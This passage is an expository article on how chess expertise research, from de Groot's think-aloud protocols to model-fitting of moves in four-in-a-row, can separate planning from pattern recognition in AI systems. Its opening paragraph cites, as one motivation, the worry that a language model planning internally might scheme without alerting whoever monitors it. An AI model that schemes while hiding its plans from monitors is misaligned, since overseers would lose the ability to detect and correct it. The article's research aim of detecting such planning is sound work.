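# What human chess expertise research teaches about telling planning from pattern recognition in AI

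## What is the difference between planning and pattern recognition?

Planning means choosing an action by representing its possible consequences and comparing them against a goal. Pattern recognition means going from a familiar configuration to a move or a judgement without working through the consequences. Strong chess players do both, and since the 1940s psychologists have tried to find out how much of their skill comes from each. The same question applies to AI systems that learn from data or from trial and error, because nobody programmed how they choose and the method can't simply be looked up. One reason to care, given in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), is that a language model that plans without writing its plan down might scheme without alerting whoever monitors it.

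### What choosing a move involves

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so in principle a player could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this is impossible in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves. A move and a reply allow about 1,000 possibilities, so a 40-move game allows about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

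Players look a short way ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Looking ahead is measured in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. The moves and replies a player considers form a search tree, whose nodes are positions. Where the tree stops, the player needs a heuristic function, which quickly estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead.

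Shannon wrote down a simple evaluation function as an illustration. It adds up each side's pieces, with a queen worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that nothing outweighs checkmate. The function then subtracts half a point for each pawn weakness, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough guesses and warned that any chess principle probably has counterexamples.

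Suppose the two sides are equal on this count and White is choosing between two moves. White can take a pawn with the queen, or move a rook to an open file (a column with no pawns), which would give White three more legal moves than Black.

| White's move | Estimate at once | Black's reply | Estimate after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | Black takes the queen | −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | Black moves a knight | +1 |
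| Rook to open file | +0.3 | Black opposes with a rook | 0 |
| Rook to open file | +0.3 | Black pushes a pawn | +0.4 |

White should move the rook, even though taking the pawn has the higher immediate estimate, because Black will choose the reply that leaves White with the lowest score. If White takes the pawn, Black takes the queen, so White gains one point and loses nine, for a total of −8. If White moves the rook, the best Black can do is bring the count back to level, so the move is worth 0.

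The rule at work here is minimax, which passes values back up a search tree on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. Call the present position P, White's possible moves Mᵢ, Black's answers to each of them Mᵢⱼ, and the heuristic function f. White then plays the move that achieves

maxᵢ minⱼ f(MᵢⱼMᵢP)

and a deeper search adds further alternating layers of max and min. Shannon's own example gave White three moves with three replies to each. The worst replies brought the moves down to +1, −7 and −6, so White chose the first. Shannon also explained why the immediate estimate misleads in cases like the queen capture. A heuristic function of this sort makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a whole queen ahead for exactly one ply.

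Even this small search relies on pattern recognition. The heuristic function judges a position by its features, and a player who cannot examine all 30 moves needs some sense of which ones are worth examining. In many modern programs, neural networks do both jobs. A policy network gives a probability for each move in a position, and a value network predicts the outcome of the game from that position. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses both to guide a tree search. Either network can also choose moves without the search, by playing the move the policy network rates most probable or the one that leads to the position the value network rates highest. The open question about a given system is therefore usually whether it does anything beyond recognising patterns.

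### Four criteria for planning

Definitions of planning differ less between fields than one might expect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In classical AI, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In neuroscience, it means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, it has usually meant using an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because they wanted to study a network with no such model built in. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

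Those conditions, together with a demand for flexibility that comes from the psychology of habit, give four criteria:

1. The system represents future states.
2. It evaluates those states against a goal.
3. Its choice causally depends on that evaluation.
4. Its behaviour adjusts without retraining when the goal or the rules change.

A system can meet one of these and fail another, so each needs its own test. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity, could probably predict many of the future outputs, yet the task takes no planning. Probes also detect information that a network carries but never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set a stricter standard for language models, in which the representation of a future word must cause the model to produce both that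 word and earlier words that lead up to it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This still wouldn't count as planning by their standard, because the model would very likely have produced "is" whatever the capital was. A chess player fails the causal criterion by calculating a long line and then playing the move they first thought of out of habit.

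Meeting the criterion about changed goals and rules is good evidence of planning, but failing it is weaker evidence against planning. A program of Shannon's kind meets it easily. If the rule for how knights move is changed, the program's next search uses the new rule, though the knight's value of 3 came from experience with the old rule and may now be wrong. A learned network may have no input for information about the change, so it could fail even while planning by searching under the old rules.

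### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists came to require flexibility largely through experiments on rats, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews. An action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and if the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. A habit is a response that past reward has reinforced, and it persists even if the animal no longer wants the outcome.

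The standard test of whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual is outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpalatable. Next the animal gets the lever back but no food comes, so it learns nothing new from pressing. It presses less if its behavior is goal-directed and keeps pressing as before if the behavior is habitual. In another test, food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses, and goal-directed pressing falls off. People show much the same pattern. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, Tricomi and colleagues trained one group briefly and another at length before devaluing the reward. Only the briefly trained group responded to the change.

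Dolan and Dayan connect the contrast between planning and pattern recognition to two methods of choosing an action. Model-based control builds a tree of future states and actions and evaluates the outcomes by their current value, so a change in the goal or the rules alters the choice immediately. Model-free control stores an estimate of how good the results of each action have been. Using a stored estimate takes less computation, but after a change the estimate is out of date until new experience corrects it.

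A chess player who needs only a draw in the last round faces something like a devaluation test, because a win is no longer worth more than a draw. A player who plans goes over the same lines with the new goal in mind and may well aim for a dull endgame, while a player acting on habit launches the usual attack. The parallel is limited because a pattern in chess doesn't have to trigger a move. It can also supply a judgement that a search then uses, which a lever-pressing habit doesn't do.

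Weak devaluation can also make the test misleading. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that it leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. If the food has kept some of its appeal, the subject still has a reason to work for it. A chess test would have the same flaw if the old move remained nearly as good under the new goal.

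### Why good moves do not show planning

Strength of play is not one of the four criteria, because strong play is possible without planning. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a player can work out who is winning with a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary. Shannon reports that a machine built on this formula plays perfectly, and it needs to look only one ply ahead. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a device that forced checkmate with king and rook against king, an ending that can be won by following an explicit set of rules.

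Shannon also described the general case, a machine that looks up its moves in a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every possible chess position. It would match a perfect planner on every position tested, without representing any future positions at the moment of play.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block bases an argument about intelligence on a machine that looks up its replies. Programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The machine finds one that begins the way the present conversation has and types out the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list. He also describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones makes brilliant moves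 this way, but the grandmasters come up with all of them.

One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is its size. Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly 10⁴³, and Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's failing is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The objection from size deserves more weight in chess than Block gave it, because the question there is about actual systems, and none stores 10⁴³ entries. But a much smaller table could pass a test by covering only the positions in it.

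A third possibility, between the planner and the table, is a network trained to reproduce the results of search in a single pass. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built one in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest. All the search happens before play, which is what "amortized" means here.

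Their largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. (Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points in four.) Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and the same network rated 2299 against other programs. Memorisation cannot explain the result, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions outside the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which had starting positions that appeared in the training data.

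It is unclear whether the network is planning. It is built to evaluate moves and choose based on the evaluation, but its results can't show whether it represents future positions on the way to a score. Ruoss and colleagues allow that a transformer may learn to carry out step-by-step computation across its layers. They also report that in crushing positions the network sometimes wanders between several winning lines without finishing the game, and they had to use Stockfish to keep it on one. This looks like the absence of a plan, but it could also be because the training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100% and the network has no record of its own earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are more than "mere" pattern recognisers. That seems right about the outputs, but it leaves open whether anything inside the network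 resembles the search it imitates.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, had already asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to define a planner by its behaviour. It should generalise to new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. Bush and colleagues, who later studied the same type of network, objected that other mechanisms might produce such behaviour, and looked for plans inside the network. The four criteria match the view of Bush and colleagues, since causal dependence is a fact about the mechanism. Planning and habit may also be hard to separate in brains. Dolan and Dayan discuss evidence that the planning system trains the habit system, so that choices that once took deliberation later come straight from memory.

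### Three kinds of evidence

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) separates evidence about how well a system decides from evidence about how it reaches its decisions, and divides the second kind into behavioural and internal evidence.

Evidence of performance consists of engine grades, puzzle scores, ratings and the like. A table of stored answers could supply any amount of it.

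Researchers can study how a player chooses moves by changing the time available, the goal or the rules and observing how the choices change, or by asking the player to think aloud. This evidence cannot rule out a lookup table, because a large enough table could hold answers for every condition. But each new condition multiplies the entries required, which can make a table very implausible.

Internal evidence comes from inspecting the computation and altering it. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a neural network's internal activity with activity from another input and see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) explains why a probe alone is not enough. A probe can show what information a network encodes, though a sufficiently flexible one may only have memorised its labels. An intervention shows what the network uses. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen intervened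 on the Qwen-3 language models. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had internal features for "accountant" active before it produced "an". Across examples of this type, switching off such features made the models worse at producing "an" where it was correct.

Recent chess research has mostly studied performance. Ciancarini and Pareschi's mapping study, from September 2026, classified 84 studies from 2023 to 2026 by the parts of strategic reasoning they examined. Move selection appeared in 63, calculation and search in 24, and strategic planning, meaning the formation or comparison of longer-term plans, in 17. A study could fall into more than one category. Of the 28 studies that involved language models, 19 examined move selection and eight examined planning. Of the 38 that involved people, 31 examined move selection and three examined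 planning.

Ciancarini and Pareschi rightly did not accept good moves as evidence of planning, which helps keep the count of 17 low. The counts are still somewhat uncertain. No second researcher independently coded the whole set, and the map does not separate studies that looked inside a system from studies that left planning untested. It also starts in 2023, so it leaves out decades of psychology research in which chess masters thought aloud at the board.

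## What did chess masters' spoken thoughts reveal?

In the 1890s, Alfred Binet used a questionnaire to ask chess masters how they played without seeing the board. But choosing a move can take half an hour, and after the first few minutes nobody can reliably reconstruct the order of their thoughts. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1978) gives this as a reason for having players speak while they were still choosing. The transcript of what they say is called a think-aloud protocol. De Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player when he began the sessions, which ran from 1938 to 1943. The study first came out in Dutch in 1946.

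### De Groot's experiment

He found his 22 players wherever he could, including at a hotel during a tournament and on the ships that carried competitors to and from Buenos Aires in 1939. Six were grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Four were masters, two were Dutch women's champions, and five were "experts", strong players just below master level. Three of the experts had been champions of the Amsterdam chess league. The other five players were weaker club players.

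De Groot showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as if the position had come up in one of their own tournament games, and to say everything that came into their heads, including ideas they later found faulty. A session ended only when the player moved a piece, because players often announced a decision and then went on thinking. De Groot had no tape recorder and wrote everything down by hand.

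De Groot used 34 positions, but the best-known comparisons rest on position A, which 19 players saw. It came from one of his own games, and White wins by taking a knight in the centre with a bishop. Fully proving that the capture wins takes a long analysis, but a player can choose it without one. De Groot thought depth of calculation was not the main obstacle for the weaker players. Many of them never mentioned the capture, which gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight.

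The longer protocols run through four phases. In orientation, the player counts the pieces, judges who stands better and notes some possible plans. In exploration, the player tries a few moves to a shallow depth. In investigation, the search is deeper and more directed. In proof, the player checks the favoured move and assembles an argument for it. Players often return to a move they had dropped and calculate it further, which De Groot called progressive deepening. Nico Cortlever, a Dutch master who spent 15 minutes on an endgame, came back to the same rook move in all four phases. De Groot's explanation was that players initially set moves aside provisionally, on little evidence, and demand more evidence as the decision gets closer.

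Players who talk like this are clearly representing future positions and judging them against what they want, but it is less clear that this judgement decides the move. De Groot found that the spoken argument was almost always incomplete and a feeling or hunch sometimes finally decided the move.

### From speech to a search tree

A short protocol in Gobet's *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998) shows how researchers turn such talk into numbers. A 24-year-old expert looking at position A spent two minutes on orientation, during which he noticed White's isolated pawn and decided to aim for an attack on the king. The rest of the protocol divides into 12 episodes. An episode starts whenever the player returns to the position on the board and names a move that White could play immediately, called a base move. Six of the episodes went as follows.

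| Episode | Line the player described | Depth in plies | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop takes on f6, bishop takes back, knight to e4, bishop to g7 or e7 | 4 | New base move, with a branch at the end |
| 2 | Rook to e1 | 1 | New base move |
| 5 | Knight takes on d5, bishop takes back, bishop takes, knight takes, knight to g4 | 5 | New base move |
| 8 | Knight takes on d5 | 1 | Reinvestigation, after other moves in between |
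| 11 | Queen to d2, then eight more plies | 9 | Immediate reinvestigation of the move from episode 10 |
| 12 | Pawn to b4, then eight more plies | 9 | Reinvestigation of the move from episode 6 |

Every position the player mentions is a node, so the first episode has five. Together, the 12 episodes form a search tree, in which Gobet counted 52 nodes, eight base moves and three reinvestigations. The maximum depth was nine plies, and the mean depth, taken over the longest line in each episode, was about 3.7. The tree has gaps that a computer's search tree would not have. In one line, the player moved the queen to d2 and went straight to White's next threat without saying what Black would do in between. Gobet marked such gaps as "no move" and did not count them toward the depth.

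The player finally pushed the pawn to b4, which scored 1 on a scale from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning). He had twice looked nine plies ahead, but the winning capture was not among his eight base moves. He came close in episode 5, when he considered the same exchange on d5 but started it with the knight instead of the bishop. According to De Groot's analysis, that order lets Black escape. Searching deeper would not have helped him much, because he could only compare the moves he thought of trying.

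### Grandmasters, experts and club players

De Groot mainly compared five grandmasters with five experts on position A. In 1986 Gobet gave the same position to 48 Swiss men, 12 at each of four levels, with a limit of 30 minutes. The masters had Elo ratings from 2200 to 2450, the experts from 2000 to 2200, the class A players from 1800 to 2000, and the class B players from 1600 to 1800. The table gives the average for each group.

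| | Grandmasters, De Groot | Experts, De Groot | Masters, Gobet | Experts, Gobet | Class A, Gobet | Class B, Gobet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of move (0 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Base moves | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Nodes | 35.0 | 30.8 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
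| Maximal depth (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

The grandmasters chose far better moves than the experts after searches of about the same size. Four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the win. The grandmasters also varied widely in how much they searched. Alekhine mentioned 20 moves and Euwe 76, and both found the win. De Groot concluded that experience lets a grandmaster see at once what a position is about and where to look, and he supported this with a test of memory for positions seen for a few seconds.

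Gobet's larger sample showed more differences. Mean search depth rose from 2.9 plies in class B to 5.0 among the masters, or about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points. Masters considered 3.2 base moves on average, compared with 6.5 for class A players, and took about a minute to familiarize themselves with the position, compared with four for class B players. The number of nodes and the maximal depth did not differ reliably between skill levels. A class A player searched the longest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that the player couldn't judge the positions he was reaching, so he kept going until he arrived at an endgame simple enough to understand.

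Gobet compared these results with the predictions of two accounts of chess skill. If skill lies mainly in search, stronger players should visit more nodes and look deeper. If it lies mainly in pattern recognition, they should consider fewer base moves, stay with each one longer, and need less time for orientation. All three recognition predictions held. Of the two search predictions, only greater depth held, and only for mean depth.

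This favours recognition, but less strongly than the tally suggests. Gobet himself points out that familiar patterns should make it easier to imagine the next few moves, so recognition could deepen search too. He also argues that recognition can shorten a search, since a player who can judge a position at sight doesn't need to look further. Both points are plausible, and if both hold, search depth alone is weak evidence of how much a player relies on patterns.

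Gobet also calculated that Elo rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the moves chosen. After he removed the part associated with search depth and number of nodes, rating still accounted for 17.6%. Something other than the amount of search was therefore helping the stronger players. Gobet thinks it probably included pattern recognition, which the study did not measure directly.

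### Did de Groot find no difference in depth?

De Groot recalls in the preface to his book that he had expected masters to calculate deeper and that "they did not". In 2008 Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet complained that people were misquoting him as having found no difference between experts and novices. His main comparison included no novices. Psychologists use "expert" for people at the top of a field, but de Groot's experts were the weaker of his two groups, which probably made the mistake easier. Loose summaries won't have helped either, such as the one in Gobet's own 1998 article, which describes the finding as a lack of difference between "top level players and amateurs". That description is true only if the amateurs include champions of Amsterdam. Only two protocols from de Groot's club players on position A were suitable for Gobet's comparison, and their mean depth was 3.5 plies, against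 5.4 for the grandmasters.

The psychologist Dennis Holding raised a more serious objection in 1985, arguing that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth even if there was one. Gobet estimates that de Groot's grandmasters were about 400 Elo points stronger than his experts. Based on the Swiss results, they should therefore have searched roughly 1.2 plies deeper on average. With five players in each group, and as much variation among them as de Groot's players showed, a study would miss a difference of that size more than half the time. De Groot's data therefore can't show that grandmasters and experts search equally deep.

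Holding also pointed to newer evidence that stronger players do search deeper. In 1981 Charness had found that mean depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points. Gobet presents the counterargument that Charness's best players were only experts, so his result can't show whether the trend holds for grandmasters. Charness himself suggested that depth might stop increasing at high levels. In 1990 Saariluoma reported an inverted U, with search increasing up to master level and then falling. He gave players ten minutes for each tactical position. Masters searched the most, with 52 nodes and an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster averaged 23 nodes and 3.6 moves.

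Holding was right that de Groot's evidence was too thin, and Gobet's results support him on mean search depth, but the effect is modest on position A. Gobet's masters looked about two plies further ahead on average than his class B players, even though they were rated about 600 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player hardly ever wins.

### Harder positions give different answers

Position A may not have given strong players much reason to search. A player who knows enough to judge the resulting positions can establish that White is winning by looking at most nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions instead and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and visited many more nodes. Some values for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that previous research had vastly underestimated how much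 experts can search, and that players use search or recognition depending on what the task demands.

Campitelli's *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003) gives detailed results for four players, who had up to 30 minutes for each of three difficult positions. Search depth averaged 10.8 plies for the grandmaster, 10.5 for the international master, 7.4 for the expert and 2.8 for the class B player. The grandmaster's longest line ran to 39 plies.

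The differences between positions are at least as striking. The grandmaster's mean search depth was 4.8 plies in a position that de Groot had also used, 8.5 in an endgame and 19.0 in a middlegame that required long calculation. A study using only the first of these would have found about the same depth as on position A. The class B player stayed at about three plies in both of the positions for which there are data. Perhaps strong players can search more deeply but do so only when they have to. Four players are too few to be sure, and in the endgame the expert searched deeper than the grandmaster. Campitelli also told the players that the endgame and the middlegame each had a single solution, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

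How much a player searches also depends on effort. In the position that both studies used, Euwe visited 25 nodes in seven minutes, while Campitelli's grandmaster visited 310 in half an hour. Euwe was a world champion, so he could probably have searched more. De Groot noted that his grandmasters could not or would not concentrate on an experimental problem as they would in a tournament, and Alekhine implied at the end of one session that he would take more trouble in a serious game. A protocol records how deeply a player searched on that occasion, and the same player might have searched much deeper with more at stake.

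In the most recent of these replications, *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) gave two positions to six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still found that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions and matched the predictions of pattern recognition models. A difference in speed is hard to interpret for the same reason as a difference in depth, since a player with more patterns in memory might also come up with moves more quickly.

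### What speech leaves out

All these figures are counts of what players said. De Groot described several reasons why players' speech leaves out some of their thinking. They are unaware of some steps, go through others too quickly to report them, and find some thoughts hard to put into words. Players also keep mistakes to themselves. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and chess journalist, began one session with polished but noncommittal remarks about the position. Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thinking, so he probably considered more than the 20 moves he mentioned on position A.

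Spoken protocols are likely to contain more of a player's calculation than of the recognition that guided it. Players calculate in sequences of moves they can name, but recognition is fast, and they often can't report how it works. A player may say that a move looks right without being able to say why.

De Groot quotes a rule from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who had used the method before him, that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it includes but not about what it leaves out. If a player describes a line nine plies long, that is good evidence of looking nine plies ahead, but a player who describes only two plies may have looked further without saying so. Protocols are therefore much better evidence that a player looked ahead than that two groups looked equally far.

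Speaking might also change the thinking it is meant to record. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud put into words the information they are already attending to in short-term memory. In their model, speaking changes the course of thought only if the instructions make people report things they would not otherwise have attended to, such as the reasons for their actions.

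De Groot's instructions mostly stayed on the safe side of that line, but they required players to name pieces and squares exactly, where a player alone at the board would think "he takes, I take". Most players said this slowed them down, and de Groot suspected that it also made their thinking more organised than usual. The effect varied between players. Euwe felt that his protocols gave a fair picture of how he thought in real games, while the grandmaster Salo Flohr struggled to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Differences between players' search trees therefore partly reflect how easily they talk. As a check, in eight of the sessions de Groot had players think silently for the first 10 or 15 seconds and then report what they had seen.

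Coding the players' spoken thoughts also adds some uncertainty. De Groot admitted that several of his counts depended on where he judged that orientation ended and the search proper began, although he didn't think this changed the overall picture.

A protocol also can't establish whether the calculation produced the move. In de Groot's last phase, the player checks a move they already favour, so a long line may come after they have effectively decided. Paul Keres's protocol on position A was conspicuously short. It ended with the statement that White would win after the bishop takes the knight, a judgement de Groot believed Keres had reached by intuition. Keres did look a few plies ahead, but the transcript doesn't show whether he would have played a different move without looking ahead.

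## Can planning depth be measured from moves alone?

A think-aloud protocol depends on what players can put into words. Researchers can avoid this limitation by recording only the moves and working out how far ahead a player would have to look to choose them. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of planning to people's moves in a simple board game and found that people searched deeper as they gained practice. The method is better for detecting a change in depth than for measuring how many plies ahead anyone looks, and researchers using it could mistake a player who knows more patterns for one who searches deeper.

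### A smaller game than chess

Chess is too complicated for this method. It has many patterns that players learn only through long experience, and a model that leaves them out predicts individual players' moves badly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026) that there is still "no process-level theory of human planning in chess". Most laboratory tasks, on the other hand, are too simple. In a task with only two choices in a row, nobody can plan further than two steps, so the task can't show how experts differ from beginners.

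Van Opheusden and colleagues chose four-in-a-row as a compromise. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, too many to search exhaustively, but a few simple patterns are enough to judge a position roughly. It was also new to the participants, so the researchers could watch them improve.

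### How the model chooses a move

Like Shannon's chess program, the model has a heuristic function and a search tree. The heuristic function adds up the features on the board:

V(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, own) − Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, opponent)

Here s is the position, φᵢ is how strongly feature i is present for each player, and wᵢ is its weight. There are five features:

- closeness to the centre of the board
- two adjacent pieces with room to become four
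- two pieces with a gap, on a line of four squares that is otherwise empty
- three pieces on a line of four squares, with the last square empty
- four in a row

Another constant scales the pattern weights of the player to move. Three in a row is worth more to that player, who can win immediately, than to the opponent, whose line can still be blocked.

To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

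1. With a certain probability it makes a random move and skips everything below.
2. It drops some features at random, each at a particular place on the board, and ignores them for the whole search. It can therefore miss a win in one move, as people sometimes do.
3. It estimates the value of the position after each legal move, adds random noise to each estimate, and prunes every move that falls too far below the best one.
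4. It follows the best moves for both sides to the end of the tree built so far. This line is called the principal variation. It then expands the tree from that end, estimating and pruning as before.
5. It passes the new values back by minimax. It then either stops, with a fixed probability, or repeats step 4.
6. It plays the move that now has the highest value.

This way of growing a tree is called best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves with estimates of 2.3 and 1.8. The search first examines White's replies to the move with the higher estimate. If White's best reply lowers that estimate to 0.3, the search switches to the other move, which now has the higher estimate. Some branches therefore end up much deeper than others.

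### From moves to planning depth

The model has ten parameters, which van Opheusden and colleagues condense into three measures.

| Parameters | What they control | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Five feature weights and the scaling constant | How the player judges a position | Heuristic quality |
| Stopping probability and pruning threshold | How long and how selectively the player searches | Planning depth |
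| Feature drop rate | How often the player overlooks a feature | Feature drop rate |
| Lapse rate | How often the player moves at random | None |

Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make a person's actual moves most probable. Nobody can calculate that probability directly, because it depends on every possible combination of dropped features, noise and stopping points. The researchers estimate it by simulation. For each recorded position, they run the model until it happens to play the person's move. If that takes K attempts, the estimated log-probability of the move is

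−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

A match on the first attempt scores 0, and a match on the fourth scores about −1.83. This technique, inverse binomial sampling, is noisy but gives the right answer on average. The researchers then search for the parameters with the highest total score, which takes about an hour per person on 20 processor cores.

A player's planning depth is the average length of the principal variation when their fitted model runs on 5,482 positions from real games. Everyone's depth comes from the same positions, so differences between players depend only on the fitted parameters, chiefly the stopping probability. A player gets a high planning depth if a model that searches for a long time best explains their moves. This is a different quantity from the depth counted in a protocol.

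### How well the model predicts people

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. When van Opheusden and colleagues tested the model on moves they had not used to fit it, it predicted 40.8% exactly, far more than choosing empty squares at random would. Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from people's and were right only 55.4% of the time.

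Neither result shows that people search. The comparison with 22 alternative models is more useful for showing this. Some lacked a component, some replaced one, and some had extra features. One version had no search tree beyond the first ply, so it played the move with the best immediate estimate. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that a model needed features, tree search and a way to overlook features to predict people's choices. The versions with and without a tree differed most in positions that require long calculation. In one of these, the version without a tree chose a losing move, while the full model chose a move that draws through a forced sequence of ten moves.

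Thinking times and eye movements, which were not used to fit the model, provide a further test of it. An added rule ended the model's search once further work was unlikely to change the choice, and the size of the resulting tree was used to predict how long people would think. The correlation was modest, averaging 0.35 across participants. In a separate experiment that tracked the eyes of ten players, the squares the model's search visited matched the squares people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. People also looked at squares in the model's principal variation up to seven moves deep, though they looked more at those near the start.

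The eye movements are the best evidence that players represent future positions, because they are recorded while a player is choosing a move, not inferred from the move chosen. They aren't conclusive, because a square that matters later in a line may also draw attention by being next to pieces already on the board.

### What changed with practice

Thirty people then played computer opponents over five sessions, for about three and a half hours in all. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Changes in the feature weights lowered ratings by about 7 points, and the remainder is unexplained. The margins of error on the two gains are 11 and 12 points, so the data don't show that overlooking fewer features mattered more than deeper planning.

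Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply over the whole experiment. Players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the increase.

The result also held outside the laboratory, among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app. Depth again rose, by a little under one ply between the first 20 games and the last 20, and players overlooked fewer features. Unlike the laboratory group, the app users also improved their feature weights, because they started with worse ones and had more to learn.

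Another experiment tested the depth measure by limiting thirty people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. If planning depth reflects how much a person computes, it should rise with the time available. It rose by about 0.6 plies between the shortest and longest limits. But the players did not get any stronger against the computer opponents, whose decisions were unaffected by the limit. According to the fitted model, people overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

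That explanation is possible, but it comes from the same fit that produced the rise in depth. Extra search makes the model play better and extra oversights make it play worse, so a fit that overestimated both would also predict unchanged strength. The experiment supports the idea that the measure tracks thinking time, but it is weaker evidence that the model has correctly separated search from attention. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) found that more time improved moves only where calculation could change the best choice.

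### How far ahead do beginners look?

The fitted depths lie between four and six plies. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than participants reported and more than earlier studies had found. They give two reasons. Noise builds up along each branch of the model's tree, so the later moves in a line are only loosely planned. The model also stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When the researchers add a rule that ends such searches early, the estimated depth falls. Moves alone can't determine how strict that rule should be, so they can't determine the absolute depth. Estimated depth still increased with expertise across a range of settings.

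A later study arrived at a much lower number for people who had never played the game in front of them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, first released as a preprint in 2025, created 121 games by changing the board, the winning condition or the number of pieces a player could place. They had 302 people play some of these games once each, for a total of 9,892 moves. They then compared three models:

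- The Intuitive Gamer looks one ply ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness.
- The Expert Gamer is a version of the four-in-a-row model. It searches about five plies deep and has a more sophisticated heuristic function.
- The Random Gamer picks any legal move.

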